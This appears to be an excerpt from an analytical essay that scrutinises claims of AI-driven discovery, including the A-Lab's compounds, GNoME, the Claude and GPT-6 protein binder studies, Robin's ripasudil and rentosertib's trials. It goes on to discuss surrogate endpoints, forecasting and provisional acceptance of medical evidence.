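### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make 58 compounds that calculations had predicted would be stable. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Software trained on published recipes proposed the ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and recorded an X-ray pattern of each product. Other software then used the pattern to identify the crystals in the powder.

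The atoms in a crystal form evenly spaced layers. X-rays reflecting off successive layers reinforce each other only at angles that satisfy 2d sin θ = λ, where d is the distance between layers, λ is the wavelength and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Each spacing therefore produces a peak at its own angle. The peak positions show the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and the peak heights depend on which atoms are where.

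To identify a crystal, a program calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would produce, then adjusts the details until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. This method, called Rietveld refinement, can only test the structures it is given. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so it calculated reference patterns from the predicted structures. The check was therefore not fully independent, because any mistake in the predicted arrangement of atoms would also be in the reference pattern.

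One such mistake is to report a known disordered mixture as a new ordered compound. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure and mix freely. Suppose a calculation predicts a new compound with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, and with each element in its own fixed positions. The known mixture can have the same proportions, but its magnesium and nickel atoms share the positions at random. With a standard copper X-ray source, both materials produce a strong peak near 43° (on the usual 2θ scale) from layers 0.21 nanometres apart. The ordered compound repeats only every 0.42 nanometres, so it also produces a weaker peak near 21°. If that peak is missing, the powder is probably the known mixture. A program given only the ordered structure to fit can still match the strong peaks and report a success.

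X-rays scatter off electrons, so the height of the extra peak grows with the square of the difference between the two elements' electron counts. Magnesium and nickel differ by 16 electrons, which makes the peak fairly easy to see. Manganese and iron differ by only one, so a similar peak would be about 250 times weaker and usually invisible. Researchers then need another method, such as neutron diffraction.

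Predictions tend to miss disorder because they usually describe a crystal at absolute zero. The A-Lab's powders reacted in a furnace, and heat favours random arrangements. For two metals mixed three to one, ideal mixing lowers the free energy per metal atom by kT(0.75 ln(1/0.75) + 0.25 ln(1/0.25)), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C the reduction is about 0.06 electronvolts, or 0.03 per atom if half the atoms are oxygen. If the ordered arrangement's calculated energy advantage is smaller than this, the metal atoms will probably be mixed at that temperature.

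In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the A-Lab's products one by one and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and that automated Rietveld refinement was not yet reliable. A similar question later arose about a compound designed by Microsoft's MatterGen system.

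Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could do a better refinement. His reply defends the robotics better than the discoveries. The A-Lab chose recipes, ran furnaces and produced crystalline powders with little help, which is useful. But the paper's title also claimed novel materials, and that claim depended on the weakest step. The critics' evidence is limited too, because a missing peak can't prove disorder when two elements have nearly the same number of electrons. It is therefore safer to conclude that the A-Lab had not shown that it made any new compound than that it made none.

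Outsiders could have this argument only because the A-Lab team had published its X-ray patterns and fits. A paper that gave just the count of 41 would have been much harder to challenge.

### GNoME's predicted crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME project made a much larger claim with less laboratory evidence. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues reported 2.2 million predicted crystal structures, about 380,000 of which they expected to be stable. The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) looked through the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Some contained scarce radioactive elements, which made them unlikely to be useful in products. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling a compound a "material" when it has no demonstrated use.

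DeepMind stood by the paper and pointed out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals (736, according to the paper). Those matches are decent evidence that the calculations can identify crystals that exist. But they cover about 0.2% of the stable predictions, and they are not a random sample, because chemists chose which crystals to make for their own reasons. GNoME's output is best treated as a list of candidates, which is still useful if it is better than the lists chemists had before.

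### How laboratories measure binding

Two recent studies of AI-designed *minibinders*, small proteins meant to attach to a chosen target protein, went beyond prediction. Many drugs work by attaching to a target, so designing a binder is often an early step in developing a drug.

The usual instrument uses surface plasmon resonance. A laboratory fixes one of the two proteins to a thin gold film and flows the other over it. As molecules attach, they change how light reflects off the gold, and the signal rises. The laboratory then switches to plain liquid, and the signal falls as molecules detach.

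The dissociation constant, K_D, measures how strongly molecules bind. It is the rate at which they let go divided by the rate at which they attach, so a lower K_D means tighter binding. At equilibrium, a concentration C of the flowing protein occupies a share C/(C + K_D) of the binding sites. At 10 nanomolar (nM), a protein with a K_D of 10 nM fills half the sites, while one with a K_D of 1,000 nM fills about 1%. The weaker protein fills half the sites at 1,000 nM. A laboratory that tests higher concentrations will therefore find more binders, though many of the extra ones will be weak.

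Very tight binding is hard to measure because the molecules separate so slowly. If a protein attaches at a typical rate of 100,000 per molar per second and has a K_D of 0.1 nM, only about 0.6% of the attached molecules let go in ten minutes. The signal barely changes in that time, so the laboratory can often report only that the K_D is below some limit.

A signal can also rise without any binding. If the sample liquid bends light differently from the plain liquid, the signal jumps abruptly, stays flat and then drops abruptly, whereas real binding usually produces a curve that levels off. A sticky protein can produce a convincing curve with almost any target, so laboratories also test it against an unrelated protein. They also need to test known binders, because every design would appear to fail if the target had lost its shape in storage.

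### Claude's binder designs

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, the names of 16 target proteins and a 16,000-word guide to running a design campaign. The models chose where on each target to bind, installed and ran specialist design software, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign. Anthropic ordered all of these designs unchanged, plus 30 more for one target, TNFα, using a selection rule it had fixed in advance.

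Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins separately. Anthropic shuffled the sequences and didn't tell the laboratories which model had produced each design or how the design had ranked. Adaptyv fixed each design to a surface and flowed the target over it at five concentrations, from 10 to 1,000 nM. Twist produced the designs, fused to part of an antibody, in human cells and used six concentrations for most targets. Twist's *Anthropic designed. Twist delivered* gives a turnaround of under 21 days for its 1,260 designs.

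One target clumped together and gave no usable results. On the other 15, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, and 14 targets had at least one binder. When each model worked on all targets in one session, 22.6% of Opus's designs bound, compared with 26.7% of Mythos Preview's. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time, but it also had 2.8 times the computing budget per target, so the gain may not come from working on targets separately.

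The two laboratories, Adaptyv and Twist, agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. If each had labelled designs as binders at random, at the same rates, they would still have agreed on about 62%, because most designs don't bind. Some disagreements had a physical explanation. Twist tested the target RBX1 attached to a partner protein that covers part of its surface, so a design that bound the covered part could pass at Adaptyv and fail at Twist.

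Anthropic labelled each laboratory's data without looking at the other's, then combined the labels using a rule it wrote after both laboratories had reported. The threshold for counting something as a binder was therefore not fixed beforehand. Researchers who choose a rule after the results are in can favour one that gives a better result, even unintentionally. One can check how much the choice mattered by recounting the binders under other rules.

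| Way of counting | Binders | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined rule | 354 of 1,320 | 26.8% |
| Adaptyv's own classification | 336 of 1,320 | 25.5% |
| Excluded target counted as all failures | 354 of 1,440 | 24.6% |
| Best-ranked sequence for each protein backbone | 200 of 809 | 24.7% |
| Binding reported by both laboratories | Roughly 250 of 1,235 | About 20% |

The last row is an estimate from the published agreement figures. The fourth row deals with near-duplicates, since many designs were different sequences built on the same backbone shape. All eight TNFα binders from one campaign shared a single backbone. The hit rate stays between 20% and 27% in every row, so the late rule probably had little effect on the main result. It could matter much more for a target with only one or two binders.

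Two cases show why Anthropic needed a rule. Adaptyv classified one design as a weak binder, but Anthropic rejected it because its signal was a square step and Twist saw no binding. Another design passed Twist's quality checks but produced the same response on an unrelated protein. Overall, Anthropic rejected one of Adaptyv's 336 binders and added 19 that Adaptyv had not counted.

One of Claude's failures gives a rough limit on the false-positive rate. None of its 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein, bound the target, although a known binder did. If the tests wrongly accepted 5% of non-binders, the chance of seeing no false positives among 90 designs would be about 1%. At 3.3%, the chance would be about 5%, so 3.3% is a rough upper limit. If that limit also held for the other targets, at most about a tenth of the 354 binders would be false positives. It might not hold, because some targets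 are stickier than others, and two of them (TrkA and latent GDF-8) had no working positive control. A future study could measure the rate directly by also testing scrambled sequences that shouldn't bind anything.

The claim of success on 14 targets is weaker than the overall hit rate. Shanehsazzadeh calls two of the successes marginal. Only three of 90 designs bound BBF-14, an artificial protein, and only one of 30 bound the enzyme 15-PGDH. These failures were hard to predict from the computer scores used to guide the campaigns. Median scores were 0.68 to 0.70 for designs against MBP, BBF-14 and 15-PGDH, and 0.72 for designs against VEGF-A, 60% of which bound.

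### Better than people?

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) bases the typical hit rate of 10% to 15% on Proteinbase, a public collection of protein designs. That average combines results from different targets, teams and methods. In Claude's campaigns, three easy targets accounted for 175 of the 354 binders, so choosing different targets could have changed the overall rate a lot.

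Adaptyv had run competitions on six of the same targets. These provide a fairer comparison because the same laboratory tested the entries with the same kind of assay.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
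| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Claude did clearly better on the first four targets, but the differences on the last two could easily be luck. Adaptyv nevertheless reports that Claude beat the hit rates of all Adaptyv's competitions, and highlights a more than threefold improvement on 15-PGDH, although that ratio compares only one binder on each side. Claude's reading list also included the competition results for four of the targets, which gave it an advantage on those, including three of the four where it did clearly better.

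For RBX1, Anthropic had the winning competition entry remade and tested on the same plate as Claude's designs. Claude's top-ranked design had a K_D of 3.9 nM and the earlier winner had 45 nM, although the winner had measured 26 nM in the competition. Using the competition figure would have made Claude's advantage look about half as large. Retesting a rival design costs little and removes a good deal of doubt, but the exact figures remain uncertain, since Twist measured the same Claude design at 8.4 nM.

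Anthropic didn't run a campaign with an expert using the same software and budget, so these results don't show how Claude compares with one, as Shanehsazzadeh acknowledges. On TREM2, the ten top-ranked designs from each of Claude's three campaigns included 10, 9 and 10 binders. Someone else's automated workflow, built around one of the same specialist tools, produced nine binders from ten designs, so the tools probably account for much of Claude's success on that target.

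### Why OpenAI's 11% is a different measurement

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence of binding to five targets. According to 羅 (2026), in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, a partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound. Of these, 18 bound to IL-17A, eight to VEGF-A, five to PD-L1, three to IL-7Rα and one to TrkA.

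The two studies tested different abilities, so their results don't show that Claude is more than twice as good as GPT-6.2 at designing proteins. Anthropic tested whether a model could run a whole design campaign with the best available tools, and specialist programs generated the shapes of Claude's proteins. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6.2 could invent the shapes itself by writing ordinary code, after researchers had supplied the target's structure and marked where to bind. Both studies used specialist software for other steps. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, notes that the program SolubleMPNN chose the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and that two more programs filtered the candidates. SolubleMPNN also chose most of Claude's sequences.

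The two studies had four targets in common, but the comparison is rough. If OpenAI divided its designs evenly, about 64 per target, its hit rates were around 12% on VEGF-A and 5% on IL-7Rα, against 60% and 54% for Claude. Differences between laboratories are unlikely to explain all of a gap that large. The gap suggests that specialist shape generators were still well ahead of a general model's code, so it isn't a comparison between Claude and GPT themselves. Faisal reports that OpenAI's paper gives no affinity constants, so nobody can apply the same binding-strength cut-off to both sets of binders.

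The hit rate also depends on how many designs a team tests. In the three main sets of Claude campaigns, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound their targets, compared with 44% of the top five and 28% of all 30. If Anthropic had tested only the top design for each target, it could have reported 49% with no change in Claude's ability. Both teams also filtered out many weaker candidates before testing, so neither team's hit rate describes everything the models generated.

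凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's 10.9% experimental success rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design model. The same cautions apply, because the targets and tests differed.

Even within OpenAI's study, the hit rate depended heavily on the task. When GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for existing binders of a protein called MDM2, 75 of 88 (85%) worked. When it redesigned parts of antibodies, 128 of 182 designs for one target still bound. Preserving a protein's ability to bind is much easier than creating a new binder, so a headline could accurately quote either 85% or 11%.

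### From binding to biological function

Neither study showed that its new minibinders do anything useful after binding. Anthropic did not determine the structure of any design, so every picture of a design bound to its target is a prediction. A design could bind to a different part of the target than Claude intended and still count as a success.

Whether a protein has any effect can depend on where it binds. TNFα triggers inflammation by attaching to receptors on cells, and existing drugs work by blocking that attachment. A minibinder might bind tightly to the wrong part of TNFα and fail to block the signal. A laboratory could test for this by exposing cells to TNFα with and without the minibinder and measuring their response. The controls would be an approved TNFα drug, which should reduce the response, and a small protein that resembles the minibinder but doesn't bind TNFα, which should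 not change it.

Measured binding strength can also be misleading. TNFα has three identical parts, so one molecule can bind two neighbouring designs on the instrument's surface at once. It then detaches more slowly than it would from a single design, which makes the binding look tighter. Five of Anthropic's targets have this problem, and they account for 100 of the 354 binders. Shanehsazzadeh reports those strengths only as apparent values.

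Researchers can get further evidence before any trial in patients. Biohub, a research organisation, used its own protein model to design binders against five targets in cancer and immunology. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that a crystal structure matched the prediction to within about 1.2 ångströms, roughly the width of an atom. It also reports binding on live cells and a test of function in immune cells. A crystal structure can show that a design binds in the intended way, and a functional test in cells can show that binding has an effect.

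Most of Anthropic's evidence also comes from single campaigns. Two laboratories measured the same designs, which checks the measurements, but nobody repeated the design work. Opus found TNFα binders and Mythos Preview found none, but with so few runs this could reflect chance or the software each model used. Anthropic has released its prompts, all 1,440 design models and the binding data for the 1,320 usable designs, including the failures. Another team can therefore recalculate every label or rerun the campaign, and anyone with a suitable cell test can order the sequences and test which binders work.

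## Judging a claim whose outcome takes years

A protein that binds its target in a laboratory is still years away from helping a patient, if it ever does. Drug companies, regulators and doctors have to make decisions during those years, and some of those decisions have killed people. Medicine therefore has more experience than most fields of acting on early evidence.

### Surrogate endpoints

A *surrogate endpoint* is an early measurement that researchers use to predict the final outcome for patients. Blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes, and the amount of HIV in the blood is one for AIDS. A treatment can improve the surrogate without improving the outcome. The proxies that developers use as training rewards carry the same risk.

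A measurement can predict an outcome well and still be a bad surrogate. Nicotine-stained fingers predict lung cancer, but scrubbing them doesn't prevent it. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard in 1989. Under his standard, the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the final outcome, so once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, they should learn nothing more about the outcome from knowing which treatment the patient received.

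Few surrogates meet that standard exactly, so researchers usually test one against many trials that measured both it and the final outcome. If the treatments that improved the surrogate most also helped patients most, the surrogate is probably a good guide to the next treatment of the same kind. It is less reliable for a drug that works in a new way, which is a problem when an AI system proposes a new mechanism.

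The best-known failure of a surrogate came from judging heart drugs by their effect on extra heartbeats. People who have frequent extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress, then randomly assigned each one to the drug or a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs probably caused other, fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which a count of extra beats could not predict.

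### How far one cell test should move an opinion

Most AI claims in biology rest on tests that are much less direct measures of patient benefit than a heartbeat is. Suppose 5% of the drugs that a system proposes would help patients, and a cell test passes 60% of these useful drugs (its sensitivity) and 15% of the others (its false-positive rate). Of 1,000 proposed drugs, 50 are useful and 30 of those pass, as do about 143 of the other 950. A drug that passes therefore has about a 17% chance (30/173) of helping patients.

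That is more than three times the starting figure and could easily justify another experiment, but it is far too low to justify prescribing the drug. The test also rejects 20 of the 50 useful drugs, so failing one cell test isn't conclusive either.

A positive result from a second, independent test with the same error rates would raise the 17% to about 46%. Repeating the experiment in the same cells would add much less.

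### Robin and ripasudil

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin, a group of AI agents that proposes treatments and analyses the results of testing them. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells that supports the retina to swallow and digest more debris, a process called *phagocytosis*. The researchers tested five of its suggested treatments, returned the data to Robin, and then tested ten more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

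The main evidence in this first version of the paper was that cells from one laboratory line swallowed more beads after an hour's exposure to a drug. The beads glow once a cell has taken them in, and the researchers measured the glow three hours after adding them. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells, the material this layer clears away in a real eye, but the researchers used beads because they had them available.

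The size of the effect is also uncertain. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human scientist found a 1.75-fold increase in the same experiment. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Robin's figure as 1.89, much closer to the human's. The smaller estimates are safer to use. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Robin's analysis can vary from run to run. They can have it analyse the data ten times and look for a consensus, but this doesn't remove a mistake that most of the runs share.

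Results from a single cell line often fail to generalize. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes a leukaemia experiment on compounds proposed by Google's Co-Scientist, another group of AI agents. One compound, KIRA6, was more active against one line of leukaemia cells than against two others.

*Nature* published a later version of the Robin study in May 2026. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) say in an update to their announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, that this version includes tests on primary human retinal cells, which are closer to the cells in a patient's eye than a long-established laboratory line. It also includes a second candidate, KL001, which affects the cells' daily rhythm and has never been given to a person.

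After these tests, ripasudil would still have to reach the back of the eye in a sufficient dose, make cells there clear natural debris faster, and slow the disease enough to preserve sight. The last step can fail even when the others succeed. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved pegcetacoplan for advanced dry macular degeneration because it slowed the growth of damaged areas in the retina. The European Medicines Agency recommended against approval in 2024 because slower growth had not led to a meaningful benefit for patients. The two agencies had much the same data but disagreed about how much weight to give this surrogate measure.

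Other scientists questioned whether Robin's idea was new. Ripasudil blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Yamaguchi, Nakao and colleagues had already discussed ROCK as a target in retinal diseases, including macular degeneration, in *Rho-Kinase/ROCK as a Potential Drug Target for Vitreoretinal Diseases* (2017). The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Tran, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful.

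FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of the disease. The wet form involves leaking blood vessels and already has effective drugs. This defence seems fair for the narrow claim about dry disease and phagocytosis. But Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that a related ROCK inhibitor improved phagocytosis in human retinal cells, so the idea was a fairly small step beyond published work. Andrew White of FutureHouse told Tran that, however obvious the idea was, "it will be helpful for patients at the end of the pipeline". There is no evidence for that yet, because nobody has tested ripasudil in patients with the disease.

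### Rentosertib

Rentosertib has come much closer to the final outcome. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, an AI system identified the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and AI also generated the molecule. Getting from the target to a candidate ready for formal safety studies took about 18 months. A first trial in 78 healthy volunteers found the drug safe enough to continue.

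A Phase 2a trial then enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China, as Fierce Biotech reported in *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. For 12 weeks, they took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules. The trial mainly assessed safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* that average capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo.

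Forced vital capacity is a respectable surrogate. Regulators approved the two older drugs for the disease, pirfenidone and nintedanib, largely because they slowed the decline in this measure. The trial's weakness is its small size, with only 17 or 18 patients in each group. Xu and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the change in capacity of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres in the high-dose group and −116.1 to 75.6 in the placebo group. Calculated from these figures, the interval for the 118.7-millilitre difference between the groups runs from slightly below zero to about 245. The drug could therefore have a large effect or none.

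Choosing the best of three doses also inflates the result, by about 35 millilitres on average if none of the doses had any effect. But a real effect could plausibly appear at the highest daily dose given at once, so choosing it is less suspicious than choosing the best of three unrelated drugs.

Such a result can disappear in larger trials, as it did for ziritaxestat, a drug for the same disease that has no connection with Insilico. In an early trial with 23 patients, the drug was ahead of placebo by about 95 millilitres of lung capacity after 12 weeks. *Ziritaxestat, a Novel Autotaxin Inhibitor, and Lung Function in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Maher and colleagues, 2023) then reported two trials with 1,306 patients in total. The drug did not slow the loss of lung capacity, and its developer stopped both trials early.

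Rentosertib's trial also raised safety questions. In *The Arising — November 10, 2026*, Griffin (2026), a physician, reports that seven participants stopped treatment because of liver problems. Three patients on the highest dose went into hospital when their fibrosis suddenly worsened, while the placebo group had one such episode, which did not require a hospital stay. These numbers are too small to show that the drug was responsible. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* describes the quality-of-life results as "largely inconclusive", although measures of coughing improved at the highest dose.

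In September 2026, researchers published an analysis of blood proteins from the same trial. Six statistical models estimated that treated patients had become biologically younger. Griffin points out that treating a serious disease can change the same proteins, so the analysis can't show whether they changed because of slower ageing or healthier lungs. Because it reuses the same small group of patients, it also adds little to the evidence that the drug works.

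Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, GENESIS-IPF-3. Patients take it once a day for 52 weeks, according to CFi.CN's *英矽智能rentosertib三期启动 全球首创AI药加速落地* (2026), so the first patient will not finish before September 2027. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a smaller trial, planned for 60 patients in the United States, which could show whether the result holds outside China. Giving the drug to the first Phase 3 patient provides no evidence that it works, although CFi.CN cites analysts who think the start of Phase 3 greatly reduces the uncertainty about the drug. The start may reduce the uncertainty about whether the company can pay for and organise a large trial.

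### How AI-derived drugs fare in trials

A few drugs can't show whether AI improves the odds of success in general. The most widely quoted success rates come from a 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules. Jayanth's *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* introduces the analysis, and ProMarket summarises it. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the research firm PitchBook has since given similar rates for AI companies but different industry averages.

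| Trial phase | AI-derived drugs | Industry average (Boston Consulting Group) | Industry average (PitchBook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 80–90% | About 50% | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | About 40% | About 40% | 29% |

In September 2026, 2 Minute Medicine's *AI-Designed Drugs Hit 90% Phase I Success Rate in Trials* still gave the same range for Phase 1. Phase 3 has no meaningful success rate because AI-derived drugs are only now reaching it.

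Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it, often in healthy volunteers, so a sugar pill would pass. If 90% of useful drugs and 90% of useless ones get through, passing doesn't change the odds that a drug works. The high pass rate could still be a real achievement, since AI may be good at avoiding toxic molecules. It could also reflect a preference for familiar targets, or companies' willingness to continue with drugs that others would have dropped. Some drugs do fail, and IntuitionLabs notes that the company Schrödinger halted one in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths.

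Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether a drug helps patients, but there are too few results to show whether AI-focused companies do better or worse than the industry at this stage. BioSpace reports that these companies had completed only ten trials in PitchBook's data. If the Phase 2 rate means four successes out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%, and both industry averages fall well within it.

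A better Phase 1 success rate would still be valuable if the Phase 2 rate stayed the same. With success rates of 85% in Phase 1 and 40% in Phase 2, 34 of every 100 drugs entering trials would get through both phases, compared with 20 at the older averages of 50% and 40%. A larger number of useful drugs would reach patients, even though a drug entering Phase 2 would be no more likely to work than before.

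### Forecasts as interim evidence

While a trial is running, people can estimate how likely it is to succeed. A useful forecast includes a probability, a date and a rule for deciding the answer, such as "There is a 35% chance that GENESIS-IPF-3 will report a statistically significant benefit on its main measure by the end of 2029." A statement like "Rentosertib looks promising" is too vague to score. The forecaster also has to say in advance how the forecast will be scored if the company stops the trial early, since that is a common way for drugs to fail.

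The *Brier score* averages the squared-difference penalty described earlier, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three drugs chances of 80%, 30% and 60%, and only the first succeeds. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, so the Brier score is about 0.16. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25.

It is fairer to compare the forecaster with someone who knows only the usual success rate. If a third of such drugs succeed, that person would give each one a 33% chance and score about 0.22 here. The forecaster did better, but three drugs are far too few to separate skill from luck.

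Forecasts are useful when they combine what many people know, including doubts that never appear in a published paper, but they add no new data about a drug. In a *replication market*, researchers trade contracts that pay out if an independent team repeats a study and gets the same result. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the market's estimate of the chance of replication is roughly 70%.

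*Predicting replicability* (Gordon et al., 2021) pooled four projects of this kind from the social and behavioural sciences, covering 103 findings, about half of which replicated. The markets predicted the result correctly for 73% of the findings, counting a price above 50% as a prediction that the finding would replicate. Simple surveys of the same researchers did almost as well, with a correlation with the results of 0.56, compared with 0.58 for the markets. A survey may therefore be good enough when a market is too much trouble.

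This accuracy might not carry over to drugs. The replications took months, while a trader betting on a drug might have to leave money in the market for years. Company employees would also know things that other traders didn't. And experts can recognise a badly designed psychology experiment more easily than they can predict how a new molecule will behave in the body.

AI models can forecast too, and much faster. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) showed models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real results and one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. This task is easier than forecasting because each version contains a complete result, and the altered one may not fit together well.

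In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues tested a system on a task closer to a real decision. The system predicted which of two AI research ideas would perform better. It was right 77% of the time on published ideas, after training on similar comparisons, but only 64% of the time on unpublished ideas. The 64% figure is the better guide to how such a system would do on a new claim.

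Results in the natural sciences have been worse. *SciPredict* (2026) used 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models answered 14% to 26% correctly and human experts about 20%. The experts could better judge which questions they would get right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. Newer models may do better, and the drug forecasts in TRACES suggest that models have some ability to predict slow medical outcomes. Until a model has a good record on similar questions, its forecasts are more useful for choosing what to test next than as evidence that a claim is true.

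### Provisional acceptance

People usually need to decide whether to pay for the next experiment, start a trial or prescribe a drug, rather than whether to believe a claim completely. These decisions call for different amounts of evidence. *Provisional acceptance* means acting on a claim for a stated purpose and period, with conditions for withdrawing it. The table gives one reasonable scheme for a drug.

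| Evidence so far | Decision it can justify | Reason to withdraw | Who follows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive cell test | More laboratory tests | No effect in other cells or under natural conditions | A second laboratory |
| Consistent laboratory and animal results, and safety in volunteers | A small trial in patients | Serious harm, or no sign of an effect | The trial's safety board |
| A better surrogate in a small trial | A large trial | No benefit, or more harm than the benefit is worth | An independent safety board |
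| A better, well-validated surrogate in a large trial | Temporary approval for patients with few alternatives | The follow-up trial fails or misses its deadline | The regulator |
| Patients live longer or feel better in a large trial | Ordinary use | New evidence of harm | The regulator, with reports from doctors |

Robin's ripasudil belongs in the first row and rentosertib in the third. Publication of the Robin study in *Nature* doesn't move ripasudil down the table, and rentosertib doesn't move down because AI designed it. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* counts rentosertib as a success for AI methods at the level of benchmarks and laboratory experiments. That is a reasonable judgement about how the company found the drug, but it doesn't show whether patients should take it.

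The FDA has run a scheme like the one in the fourth row, known as accelerated approval, since 1992. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, shows how hard withdrawal can be. The agency approved it in 2011 because women who took it had fewer births before 37 weeks, but the company still had to confirm that babies benefited. The company's follow-up trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, found that the drug neither reduced premature births nor improved the babies' health. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the company objected, and doctors could prescribe it until the agency withdrew it in April 2023, four years after the trial failed.

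Two changes would have shortened this. The follow-up trial could have been well under way before approval. A law passed in December 2022 now allows the FDA to require that. Approval could also have ended automatically on a fixed date unless the company produced a positive result. Under that rule, a company gains nothing by delaying a trial it expects to fail.

No regulator oversees most AI discovery claims. A funder can partly make up for this by setting the test and the deadline when it pays for the next stage, and by paying someone other than the original team to run the test. Otherwise, follow-up depends on the people with the most to lose from a negative result.

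### The cost of waiting

Patients can die while researchers collect better evidence. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists argued that people with no other hope should not have to wait for trials that counted deaths, and they helped bring about accelerated approval. They were right about HIV. In December 1995, the FDA approved saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs, the protease inhibitors, based on surrogate measurements. Combinations that included these drugs were very effective, and annual AIDS deaths in the United States fell by more than half between 1995 and 1997.

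The harm from waiting depends on how likely the drug is to work and how much harm it does if it doesn't. Suppose 10,000 people a year have a disease, and a new drug has a 40% chance of working. If it works, it saves 20 lives for every 1,000 people treated. If it doesn't, its side effects kill 10. Compared with not using the drug, treating everyone immediately saves a net 20 lives a year on average, since 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = 20. The objection to waiting is correct in this example.

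But there are more than two options. Suppose a one-year trial with 2,000 patients, half of them on the drug, would settle the question. The next table shows the average number of lives saved over ten years.

| Policy | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| Treat everyone for ten years and never run the trial | 200 |
| Run the trial, treat nobody outside it, then follow the result | 722 |
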